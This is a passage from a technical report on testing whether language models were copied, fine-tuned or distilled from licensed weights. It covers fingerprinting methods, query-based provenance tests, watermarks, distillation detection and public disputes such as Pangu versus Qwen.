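Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. If the models are related, this rotation will be close to a simple reordering. The researchers compared the methods on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models. The table gives the share of related pairs that each method detected at a cut-off that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs.

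| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REEF | Activations | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of attention weights by layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Embeddings | 100% |

Zhang and Goldstein designed the winning method, so an independent replication would be useful. A 1% false-positive rate is also too high for routine checks, since a holder with 200 models of its own would face about two false matches.

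Results for REEF vary a good deal between studies. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that REEF and HuRef both identified the correct base model for all 48 derivatives tested. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that REEF, tested on a registry of 34 models, ranked the correct parent first in only 15 of 22 cases, but in the top three in 21.

Part of the difference is probably that the studies tested different things. Choosing the closest of six model families is fairly easy if the parent is certain to be among them. An inspector doesn't have that certainty, because the holder may have built the suspect model independently, so the LeaFBench figures are a better guide.

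*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows why it is difficult to set a fixed cut-off for REEF. Among 14 models from seven families, the unrelated pairs had an average CKA similarity of 0.718, and every pair scored above 0.5. *Beyond QA Matching* measured 0.816 between Qwen2.5-7B and its own fine-tuned version, which is not much higher. Models trained separately can develop similar internal representations, so high similarity alone is weak evidence of descent.

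Published error rates for particular kinds of alteration are scarce, and most papers report successes on a few examples.

**Pruning.** *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise a matrix, and detected all the pruned relatives of Llama 2 7B that it tested. MDIR linked Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B with a p-value of about 10^-6,918.

**Merging.** *SELF* also detected the parents of EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merged model. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions of a merge. Merging roughly averages the parents' weights, so a regression on a sample of those weights can recover the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The method needs the parents' weights or samples of them, and it can misclassify an ordinary fine-tune as a merge if the cut-off is too low.

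**Changes of architecture.** Developers sometimes turn a model into a larger mixture-of-experts model, which has many blocks of weights but uses only a few for each token. MDIR linked Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B to the smaller model it was made from. Zhu and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with StripedHyena, a model that combines parts of Mistral with a different design. They found evidence of shared embeddings and attention weights, but not of shared gate or up weights in the first layer.

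Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model with a different set of tokens. After 1.64 billion tokens of training, MDIR did not detect the retrained model's relationship to the original. After 3.28 billion, it did, with a p-value of about 10^-4,750. An inspector who looked only at the embeddings soon after such a change would have missed the relationship.

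P-values like these are less conclusive than they sound. MDIR's formula assumes that the best rotation between unrelated models is completely random. The paper proves this when one set of embeddings is random numbers, but trained embeddings also reflect the language they represent. The paper's control experiment is reassuring because small models trained on the same data from different random starts showed no significant match. Even so, the chance that an inspector is wrong is far higher than 10^-4,750 because of possible mistakes such as loading the wrong file.

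A match also does not establish which model came first. Neither MDIR nor the tests by Zhu and colleagues can distinguish a parent and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of a common ancestor. The inspector will need marks, logs or saved checkpoints to rule out descent from a published earlier version.

A full comparison may not be necessary on every visit. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 of the 15,000 megabytes in a seven-billion-weight model. They compared 15 public models with eight possible parents and correctly classified all 13 related pairs and all 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true error rates could be as high as about 21% for missed relatives and 3% for false matches, at 95% confidence. The tool samples from fixed positions that anyone can look up, so an authority should choose its own positions after the holder has committed to its hashes.

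### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes the model as a design that spreads work more evenly across chips. Four days later an anonymous GitHub account called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made the model by expanding Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPOST, reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

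The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention weights, calculated by the method that Zhang and Goldstein call PDF. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, without continuing the training of anyone else's model. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. Shared code would not directly explain similar weights, though it could lead to similar design choices. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

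PDF reduces each attention matrix to a single number, its spread, and compares how these numbers change from the first layer to the last. A correlation of 0.927 does not mean a 92.7% chance of copying, because two smooth curves can correlate strongly without a common origin. For example, the numbers from 1 to 50 and their squares have a correlation of 0.97. Developers who make similar design and training choices might well produce similar curves.

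The score was unusually high, however. Bin Adil and Aamir give the range for unrelated pairs as roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and note that people argued over the score for days before they saw this range. But the range came from the accusers' analysis. The important comparison is with unrelated models that resemble Pangu in size, design and training, and a general sample may contain few of those. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) treats models from the same series separately from unrelated models and models with a shared base, which seems a sensible precaution.

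PDF's 99.2% detection rate does not settle the matter either. Zhang and Goldstein point out that LeaFBench has no models that developers have enlarged, and HonestAGI alleged that Pangu Pro MoE was made by enlarging an existing model. The February 2026 version of their paper still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin. The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but too weak to establish descent on its own.

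An export authority with the access terms described earlier could investigate more thoroughly by fixing the cut-off in advance, running the hidden-unit test as well as PDF, and having a second laboratory repeat both. It could also test the holder's earliest checkpoints. A model that started from the licensed weights should resemble them most closely early in its training, whereas one trained from scratch should show no significant match at any stage.

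### Deliberate disguise

Most of the derivatives in these studies came from developers who had no reason to hide their models' origins, whereas a holder in breach of a licence has one. Zhu and colleagues altered three models related to Llama 2 without changing their answers. HuRef's similarity scores fell from about 1 to between 0.03 and 0.16, close to its scores for unrelated models. The researchers' robust test still detected all three, but they had designed it with such alterations in mind and do not claim that it covers every possible one. Zhang and Goldstein likewise warn that some combinations of changes might escape MDIR.

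Using several tests that rely on different features makes weights harder to disguise. Bin Adil and Aamir also suggest looking for disagreement between the tests. If a direct comparison shows almost no similarity but a test designed to ignore rearrangements shows a great deal, someone may have rearranged the weights on purpose. The inspector should then ask for the training logs and checkpoints. If no test shows any similarity, that is fairly good evidence that the weights are independent when the holder has cooperated, but weaker evidence when the holder had the skill and motive to disguise them.

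## Testing a model through its answers

An inspector often cannot read a suspect model's weights. The holder may refuse access, or the model may belong to a foreign company that never signed a licence and sells only the model's answers. The inspector can still send the model questions. If the exporter planted a secret mark, the inspector should first try the prompts that reveal it. The tests below need no mark, so an authority can also use them on weights exported without one.

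### Counting matching words

Where many different words could come next, a fine-tuned model often still picks the same one as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this habit:

1. Write prompts that break off where many continuations are possible, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". A prompt like "To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model will add "be".
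2. Give each prompt to the suspect and to the reference copy, and record the next token that each model rates as most likely.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two models agree.
4. Calculate the same share for the suspect and each of several control models. These resemble the reference copy in purpose and ability but are not ancestors of the suspect.
5. Test whether the suspect agrees with the reference copy significantly more often than with every control.

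Some services pick each word partly at random. The tester can then send a prompt several times and take the most frequent answer.

As an invented example, suppose a suspect agrees with the reference copy on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%. If there were no real difference, both figures would be estimates of a single rate of about 55%, and the standard error of the gap between them would be √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or 0.0222. The gap in standard errors is then

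z = (0.62 − 0.48) / 0.0222 ≈ 6.3

The luck of the prompts alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion tests.

This formula treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of prompts. A paired test is more exact because it counts only the prompts on which the suspect agrees with just one of the two models. If the suspect agreed with only the reference copy on 220 prompts and only the control on 80, z would be (220 − 80) / √300, or about 8.1.

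Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 public models in two collections. The first had 10 well-known base models with one to four billion weights, and 100 fine-tunes of them. The second was more varied, with 57 base models and 383 derivatives, all under a billion weights. For each suspect, they searched for a parent among all the base models in its collection, using the other base models as controls. With 3,000 prompts per model, they found 89% of the parents in the first collection and 82% in the second. Between 90% and 95% of the parents they named were correct. More prompts would not have helped much, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in the first collection and 89% in the second.

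These figures do not give the false-positive rate that an export authority needs. Every fine-tune in the first collection had a parent on the list, so a mistake meant naming the wrong parent, not flagging an independent model. Nikolić and colleagues also ran tests with a single named parent and found almost no false matches, but they picked the wrong parents at random, and most random pairs of models are easy to tell apart.

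### Why controls matter more than prompts

Adding prompts reduces only the error that comes from which prompts happened to be chosen. Suppose the invented example includes another control, a model trained on much the same text as the reference copy, and the suspect agrees with it on 61% of prompts. Against this control z is only 0.5, so the evidence of descent disappears, although nothing about the suspect has changed. With 100,000 prompts, the same one-point gap would give a z of 4.6. That is statistically significant, but a small difference in training text might explain it.

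The published results show the same pattern. In the second collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of named parents that were correct from 95% to 92%. Removing controls lowered that share far more. With four controls chosen at random, only 55% of named parents were correct in the first collection and fewer than 10% in the second. The second collection included specialised models, so a coding model might have had no other coding model among its controls.

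Even ten controls can be too few. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to two models from the research group EleutherAI's Pythia family, which were trained separately on nearly the same text, one with duplicates removed. The two agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while the closest of Nikolić and colleagues' ten controls reached 64.5%. The test therefore classified the two models as related, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. A real fine-tune of the first model agreed with it on only 77.1% of prompts, so no cut-off could have accepted the fine-tune and rejected the independent model.

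The best control for a licence would be a second model that the exporter had trained from scratch on the same data, but for a frontier model, that would cost about as much as the exported model. More realistic controls are earlier models that the exporter trained from scratch and strong models from other developers who use the same public text. The authority should also let the holder nominate controls, since the holder has the most to gain from finding a good one. But a control secretly derived from the licensed weights would raise the baseline and could hide a true match.

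Choosing prompts carefully can reduce the number of queries a test needs. From each batch of 64 candidate prompts, Nikolić and colleagues picked the one that best separated the models they already had. With 500 of these prompts, they matched the accuracy of 3,000 ordinary ones. The test loses its statistical guarantee when prompts are chosen this way, but needing fewer queries is useful when testing a third party's product, where the operator may close the tester's account.

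### Models with several ancestors

A holder might fine-tune the licensed model for its own use, then fine-tune the result again for a customer. That makes the licensed model the grandparent of the customer's model, and the authority may never see the version in between.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can identify several ancestors of a suspect model. The tester measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate model's and notes the closest candidate. The tester then shuffles the candidates' scores on each prompt 1,000 times to estimate how close the closest candidate would be if all were equally similar to the suspect. If the real closest candidate is clearly closer than that, the tester records it as an ancestor, removes it from the list and repeats the process with the rest. The test ends when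 no remaining candidate meets this standard.

The researchers collected 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. In 118 cases, they could include both a parent and a grandparent among the candidates. With 50 candidates and 100,000 prompts per model, they found both ancestors 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average. Accuracy levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts. All of these ancestors formed chains, with each model fine-tuned from the one before. The paper mentions that merging can also give a model several parents, but its experiments on multiple ancestors did not include merges.

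Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the list of named models will include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits missed ancestors, but a holder accused of a breach will care more about false matches. They also assume that all true ancestors are equally close to the suspect, but their measurements show that similarity falls with each generation. The 96% figure for parents and grandparents is therefore better treated as an experimental result than as an example of the theorem.

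When the list contained no true ancestor, the test correctly reported no ancestor at least 95% of the time. However, the researchers had chosen the unrelated candidates at random, and accuracy fell as longer lists included more models from the same families.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of controls by looking for a trace that only one training run could have left. A model is trained on batches of text, and each batch adjusts the weights to make its text slightly more probable. Later adjustments partly undo earlier ones, so the finished model gives a little extra probability to the text it was trained on last. The researchers call this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments on which old writing shows faintly under the new.

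Developers usually shuffle their training text, so an excerpt's place in the training order has nothing to do with its content. The tester takes a random sample of excerpts, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the excerpts' places in the order. A derivative should show a positive correlation. A model from a separate training run should show none, even if that run used exactly the same text, because the order would be different. The p-value is therefore exact, provided that the exporter shuffled the data.

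The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For n excerpts and a small correlation r, z is roughly r × √n. A correlation of 0.02 across 100,000 excerpts gives a z of 6.3, as strong as the invented example above. At 0.001, the tester would need about 40 million excerpts to reach the same z.

Some text is easier to predict than other text, which hides part of the signal. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model gives to the same excerpt. This correction reduced the number of queries about tenfold. It works best with a sister model trained on the same data in a different order. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, a sister model gave a p-value of 8 × 10^-20, while Meta's Llama 3 8B gave 0.008. A poorly chosen unrelated model weakens the test but does not produce false matches.

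The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, a family made by the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 to 12 billion weights each. They chose these two families because the order of the training data was available for both. They used 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens for each Pythia model and one to five million for each OLMo model. All but six of the fine-tunes had p-values of 10^-8 or less. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Six models from other training runs all had p-values above 0.1, as they should.

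Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order in an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the part of the run they tested. The test used 256 million tokens of queries and gave a p-value below 10^-4.

Many commercial services hide their output probabilities. In that case, the tester can give the model the start of an excerpt and check whether the next token it generates matches the original text. With three million excerpts and one answer to each, this test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10^-4 for an unmodified OLMo model.

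The paper estimates that a test using 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model. The test is cheap, but it involves 56 million separate requests. At 100 a second, they would take six and a half days, and most operators would notice. A licence could require the holder to provide an interface that returns the probability of every token in a supplied text, so that the test would need only one request per excerpt.

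#### Why the exporter must keep the order

The test compares the suspect model's probabilities with the known order of the training data, which nobody can read in full from the finished weights. The test is impossible unless the exporter has saved either that order or the software and settings that produced it.

The exporter's training record must also be correct. EleutherAI's documentation for one Pythia model describes it as trained on the text without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no link between the model and the order of that text (p = 0.91) but a very strong link to the order of the original text (p ≈ 10^-60), so the model is probably mislabelled. If an exporter made the same mistake in its records, a true derivative would appear unrelated.

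Each query also reveals a piece of the exporter's training data to whoever runs the suspect model. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest testing only with text the developer is willing to disclose, such as Wikipedia articles.

#### When only published text is available

The researchers also tried to identify a model from text it had already produced, without querying it. The exporter would repeat the last part of its model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time, then check whether the suspect text was unusually probable under the original model. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, though results varied widely between trials. In experiments with much smaller models, the test stopped working once the suspect model was fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

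For a model trained with 10^26 operations, repeating even the last 1% of the training takes 10^24 operations per copy. This method seems too expensive for routine checks, but an exporter might pay for it in an important case.

### Multiple-choice questions and deployment settings

In the word-matching test, the suspect model continues an unfinished sentence. A commercial product usually puts each message into a chat format and adds a system prompt, so the model may instead reply with "Sure" or ask what the user wants. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured this effect in *Stemma* by giving base models raw text while many of the suspects received the same prompts in a chat format. The test by Nikolić and colleagues then gave a related pair a higher score than an unrelated pair only 46% of the time, no better than chance. When every model received raw text, the figure across all reference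 models was 98.8%.

Stemma uses multiple-choice questions instead, so the wording of the reply matters less. From 3,000 exam questions, the tester selects 40 to which the reference copy gives a wrong answer that:

- stays the same when the tester changes the order of the options;
- is much more probable than the other options;
- is rare in an unrelated model.

Many models give the right answers, so a shared mistake is better evidence of descent. The tester asks the suspect model 40 questions, each four times with the options in different positions, and counts how often its answer matches the reference copy's. In one example, a fine-tune of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10, the number expected from guessing. When the questions were chosen at random, the scores were closer, at 32 and 21.

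Zhang and colleagues compared 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 87.8%. They set the cut-off using the same pairs, so a cut-off fixed in advance might do worse.

In a second experiment, seven of the models ran with different system prompts, role-play, instructions to reason step by step, retrieved documents and settings for choosing words. Stemma detected 93.5% of related pairs. Nearly half of the related pairs were the same weights running under different settings, and an unchanged model is easier to recognise than a fine-tune, so the result does not mean that these settings make detection easier.

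Because the exam questions are public, an authority would need a private set. The researchers took only about four and a half minutes to choose their 40 questions. They also warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for enforcement.

### What weakens each test

None of the four studies tested filters or routing, so the entries for them below are reasoned estimates. The first column covers both the test by Nikolić and colleagues and the one by Qiu and colleagues.

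| Condition | Matching answers | Training order | Stemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompts and chat formats | Can reduce detection to chance | Probably harmful, because the test needs probabilities for raw text | Little effect in tests |
| Filters | Lose some answers; unfinished sentences are easy to spot | May block passages of training text | Exam questions look fairly ordinary |
| Routing between models | Dilutes the agreement | Dilutes the correlation | Dilutes the matches |
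| Hidden probabilities | No effect | Weaker, but workable | No effect |
| Long further training | More missed derivatives | Needs many more queries | Not measured separately |
| Shared training data | False matches | No false matches | Not measured separately, though the unrelated pairs included similar Qwen models |

An ordinary filter weakens the test only to a limited extent. If it blocked a random fifth of the replies in the invented example, and the tester counted those as disagreements, the two rates would fall to 49.6% and 38.4%, but z would still be about 5. A filter built to recognise the test is a much more serious problem, because it could send every unfinished sentence to a different model. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. limit their claims to operators who are not trying to evade detection.

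Routing means passing different questions to different models, often to save money. Suppose only 30% of the prompts reach the derivative, and the rest go to an unrelated model that agrees with the reference copy 48% of the time. Overall agreement falls from 62% to 52.2%, and z falls from 6.3 to 1.9. With 10,000 prompts, z would be 5.9, so more prompts help in this case if the controls are good. The tester could also look for the kinds of questions the derivative handles, since a service may send all its coding questions to one model.

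The access terms proposed earlier would require the holder to remove filters and system prompts from its own service, and could also require it to switch off routing. But a third party's product comes with whatever settings its operator chose.

### Small models and large licences

All four studies used models much smaller than those a licence would cover. The largest model had about 3 billion weights in the study by Qiu and colleagues, 4 billion in the one by Nikolić and colleagues, 12 billion in the training-order experiments and 14 billion in the Stemma study. China's draft controls apply to any model with at least 2 trillion weights, more than 140 times the largest of these. The gap in training computation is also wide. Training a seven-billion-weight OLMo model on four trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, roughly one six-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the former US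 rule and the Chinese draft.

It is uncertain how the results would change at that scale. In the training-order experiments, larger Pythia models showed stronger traces than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But frontier developers also train on more text, and the trace of any one part may fade as more text follows it. The word-matching test depends on how often the strongest unrelated models agree with each other, which is unknown. If they agree more often than small models do, the baseline rises and a derivative will stand out less.

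A more practical problem is that Stemma depends on the reference copy's mistakes. A model that answers 95% of the 3,000 exam questions correctly leaves only 150 candidate questions, and many of those will fail the other requirements, so the exporter would need harder questions. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and a service may hide it. Stemma can still use the final answer, but a test based on the next word may have nothing useful to compare.

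The exporter could answer some of these questions by including the query tests in the pre-shipment trials proposed for marks. Running the tests on fine-tuned versions of its own model would show how many true derivatives each test misses, and running them on competitors' models would give a false-match rate for that reference copy.

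## Models trained on the outputs of the licensed weights

A holder can build a forbidden model without copying or altering the licensed weights through distillation, which uses the licensed model as a teacher. It usually has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that cover the skills the new model should have, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. Run the licensed weights on the prompts and save the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them.
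3. Discard poor answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. Train another model, the student, to produce the saved answers when it receives the same prompts.

The student can differ from its teacher in size, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If it started from its own random weights, weight-level tests will miss it. The training-order test will probably find nothing either, because the student wasn't trained on the exporter's text in its original order. Distillation is therefore the hardest breach to test for, since the inspector can only compare how the two models answer, and unrelated models can give similar answers.

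### What the student inherits

A student model trained only on the teacher's text outputs may pick up the teacher's patterns of wording and grammar. It may also assign the teacher's sentences a higher probability than it did before training.

Training on the teacher's full output probabilities passes on more information than training on its text. A saved text records only that the teacher wrote "tomatoes", but the probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary and might be 50% for tomatoes, 20% for peas and 2% for radishes. A holder that runs the weights can save all these numbers. The student should then resemble its teacher even in its less likely choices, which would help a test that reads probabilities. The size of this effect is uncertain because the main experiments below trained students on text.

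Sometimes the student and teacher start from the same base model. If that base is the licensed model, the student is also a fine-tune of it, and a weight-level test should detect that. If the exporter and the holder both started from a published model, the weights will match because of that shared origin, even if the holder did nothing wrong. Any sign of distillation would be in the changes made after that starting point.

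A holder can also use the licensed model as a judge, scoring the student's own answers so that training favours the best ones. This trains the student without any text from the licensed model, so a licence should define outputs to include probabilities and scores as well as text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that scores alone can pass on a mark, which appears in how the student presents its answers and solves problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. The mark is not yet built into the judge's weights, so a holder that runs the judge could leave it out.

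### Watermarked text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens on it more likely. The list changes with the context. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether students inherit this pattern. Their teacher, a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. A quarter of the vocabulary was green at each step, and the software made each green word about 20 times more likely relative to the others. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text from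 the same teacher, keeping the total amount of text constant.

The pattern is too faint to detect in the student's ordinary writing, because each green list applies only after one particular pair of tokens. The researchers therefore gave the student watermarked passages and checked which words it predicted at each point. When they could only query the student, they prompted it with the teacher's instructions and scored only the words that followed token pairs from the teacher's text.

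| Tester's access to the student | Tester has a record of the teacher's outputs | Watermarked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes | 1% | Below 10^-30 |
| Queries only | Yes | 1% | Below 10^-10 |
| Weights | No | 5% | Below 10^-5 |
| Queries only | No | 10% | Below 10^-5 |

The shares are of the fine-tuning data only. Five per cent of 14 million tokens is 700,000, a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a frontier model's main training run. The experiment does not show that a tester could still detect the signal if those 700,000 tokens were part of that run. Text from a second teacher should dilute the signal without creating a similar one, because that text is unrelated to the secret key.

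Sander and colleagues also found that detection depends heavily on the watermark's design. In one comparison, green lists that depended on a single preceding token gave a typical p-value of about 10^-44, while lists that depended on four gave 0.04. A second round of fine-tuning, on text written by people, raised one p-value from 10^-15 to 10^-8, weakening the evidence. The tester must also exclude repeated token sequences and words that the student could have copied from the prompt. Without these exclusions, the query test gave p-values below 10^-30 for a model that had never been trained on watermarked text.

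### Outputs designed to mark students

An ordinary watermark favours every green word equally, including words that a student would hardly ever use in that place and so learns little from. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in for the unknown student to decide which words to favour. If q is the probability that the stand-in gives a word, and G is the total probability it gives to all green words, the adjustment is

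- q × (1 − G) for a green word;
- −q × G for any other word.

If G is 0.4, a green word with a probability of 30% gets +0.18, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets +0.0006. A word that isn't green and has a probability of 50% gets −0.20. The software multiplies these numbers by a chosen strength and adds them to the teacher's scores for each word.

To test a suspect, Xu and colleagues measure the share g of green words in its answers over n different contexts. With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked model should average 0.5, and a cautious p-value is

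p = exp(−2n × (g − 0.5)²)

For example, a share of 52% over 10,000 contexts gives a p-value of about 0.0003, and a share of 53% gives about 1.5 × 10^-8.

In one experiment, researchers marked a seven-billion-weight teacher model's solutions to 7,473 school maths problems and trained three-billion-weight student models on them. In the hardest setting, the tester could only query the student, had no record of its training text and had used a different model as the stand-in. The method detected 55% of marked students, compared with 24% for an ordinary watermark, and flagged none of the 100 unmarked students. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

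At this strength, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% when the mark was lighter. All the training data in this test carried the mark. When the researchers mixed in unmarked answers, detection weakened, and neither method worked well when the share of marked answers was low. They tested only one teacher.

A more basic problem is that the software that picks the words adds both kinds of watermark, so a licence holder with readable weights can avoid them by using other software. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes training a model to produce watermarked text without special software, but the model lost this ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Watermarks work better in a sealed deployment, where the exporter controls the software.

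Some providers are now deploying watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Regulators are among the organisations that can apply to use the detector, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark is meant to identify AI-written text, so its effect on models trained on that text would need separate tests.

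### Identifying the teacher without a mark

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five teacher models had produced a student model's training data. They trained GPT-2 students on summaries, answers and instructions from one teacher at a time. Text similarity was almost useless for identifying the teacher. Using sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, they identified the correct teacher in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% by guessing. They list students with more than one teacher, and teachers trained on the same data, as untested problems.

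A stronger method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect text from each candidate teacher and measure the student's loss on it, which is lower when the student finds the text more probable. They subtract this from the loss of an earlier checkpoint:

score = earlier checkpoint's loss − student's loss

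Suppose the student's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on teacher A's text and from 0.80 to 0.75 on teacher B's text. The larger drop on A's text, 0.30 compared with 0.05, suggests that the student was trained on A's outputs. Comparing only the final losses would instead point to B, because B's text is easier for the student.

Rawat and colleagues made 24 students by training four small models on the outputs of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that had improved and identified the correct teacher of each from four candidates. They also picked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it. In another experiment, training on 32 examples was enough to reveal the teacher. But each student's fine-tuning data in the controlled experiments came from only one teacher, so 32 examples hidden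 among thousands from other sources might leave no detectable trace. The researchers leave students with more than one teacher to future work.

An inspector first has to establish whether any of the candidate models was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues named the best candidate only if it beat the second by a set margin. They detected 13 of the 19 students, and all six misses were students of the same Llama model. When they removed the true teacher from the list, they wrongly named no model if they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers. If they had set it without that teacher's students, they wrongly named a model in 5 of 19 cases. An exporter could reduce this risk by distilling several students from its own model before shipment and using them to set the margin.

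The method also needs output probabilities and a suitable earlier checkpoint, which the access terms proposed above would provide. It failed on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs when the testers had R1's final answers but not its reasoning. This would matter less for a licensed model, because an authority with the reference copy can generate the full reasoning itself. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused competitors of distilling its models, so independent replication would be valuable.

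### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's preferences, even when the outputs never mention those preferences. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that was not a three-digit number or a separator. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.

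In one version, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers after this training, compared with 8.9% before. When the researchers left out the system prompt they had used in training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also varied with the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

This makes hidden traits a poor basis for a licence test, since a holder could remove them by accident. All the fine-tuning data came from one teacher, so the experiment does not show how much data from other sources it would take to erase the effect. But the paper's title may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

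### When both models learned from a third

If the exporter trained the licensed model partly on public text written by DeepSeek-R1, and the holder independently trained its own model on the same text, the holder's model might resemble the licensed one more closely than any unrelated control does. Adding R1 to the list of candidate teachers could reveal the common source, but only if the tester knows to include it. The exporter should therefore record which other models' outputs it used in training.

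For their controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues mostly paired teachers and students from different US companies, because legal restrictions make earlier distillation between them less likely. When they tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview both ranked near the top of the possible teachers. Either could have been a teacher, or one could have ranked highly because it resembles the other. The researchers treat such results as preliminary.

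A watermark with a secret key largely removes this explanation, because a third developer's text should not contain the pattern. The watermark does not show how the teacher's text reached the student. Customers may have posted the licensed model's answers online, where another developer collected them. Accidental collection would be less plausible if a large share of the training data were watermarked, but the tests mainly show whether the watermark is present and do not measure the share precisely.

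### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, the evidence in public disputes about distillation came mainly from the developers of the teacher models. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had distilled its models. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the claim, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate and widely used training method. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded when the article was published.

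The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could reach honestly. Anthropic's case depended on connections between the accounts. Rawat and colleagues note that providers mainly detect distillation through records of requests, internet addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure.

Claims without such records met more skepticism. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distillation over its Kimi K3 model, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence.

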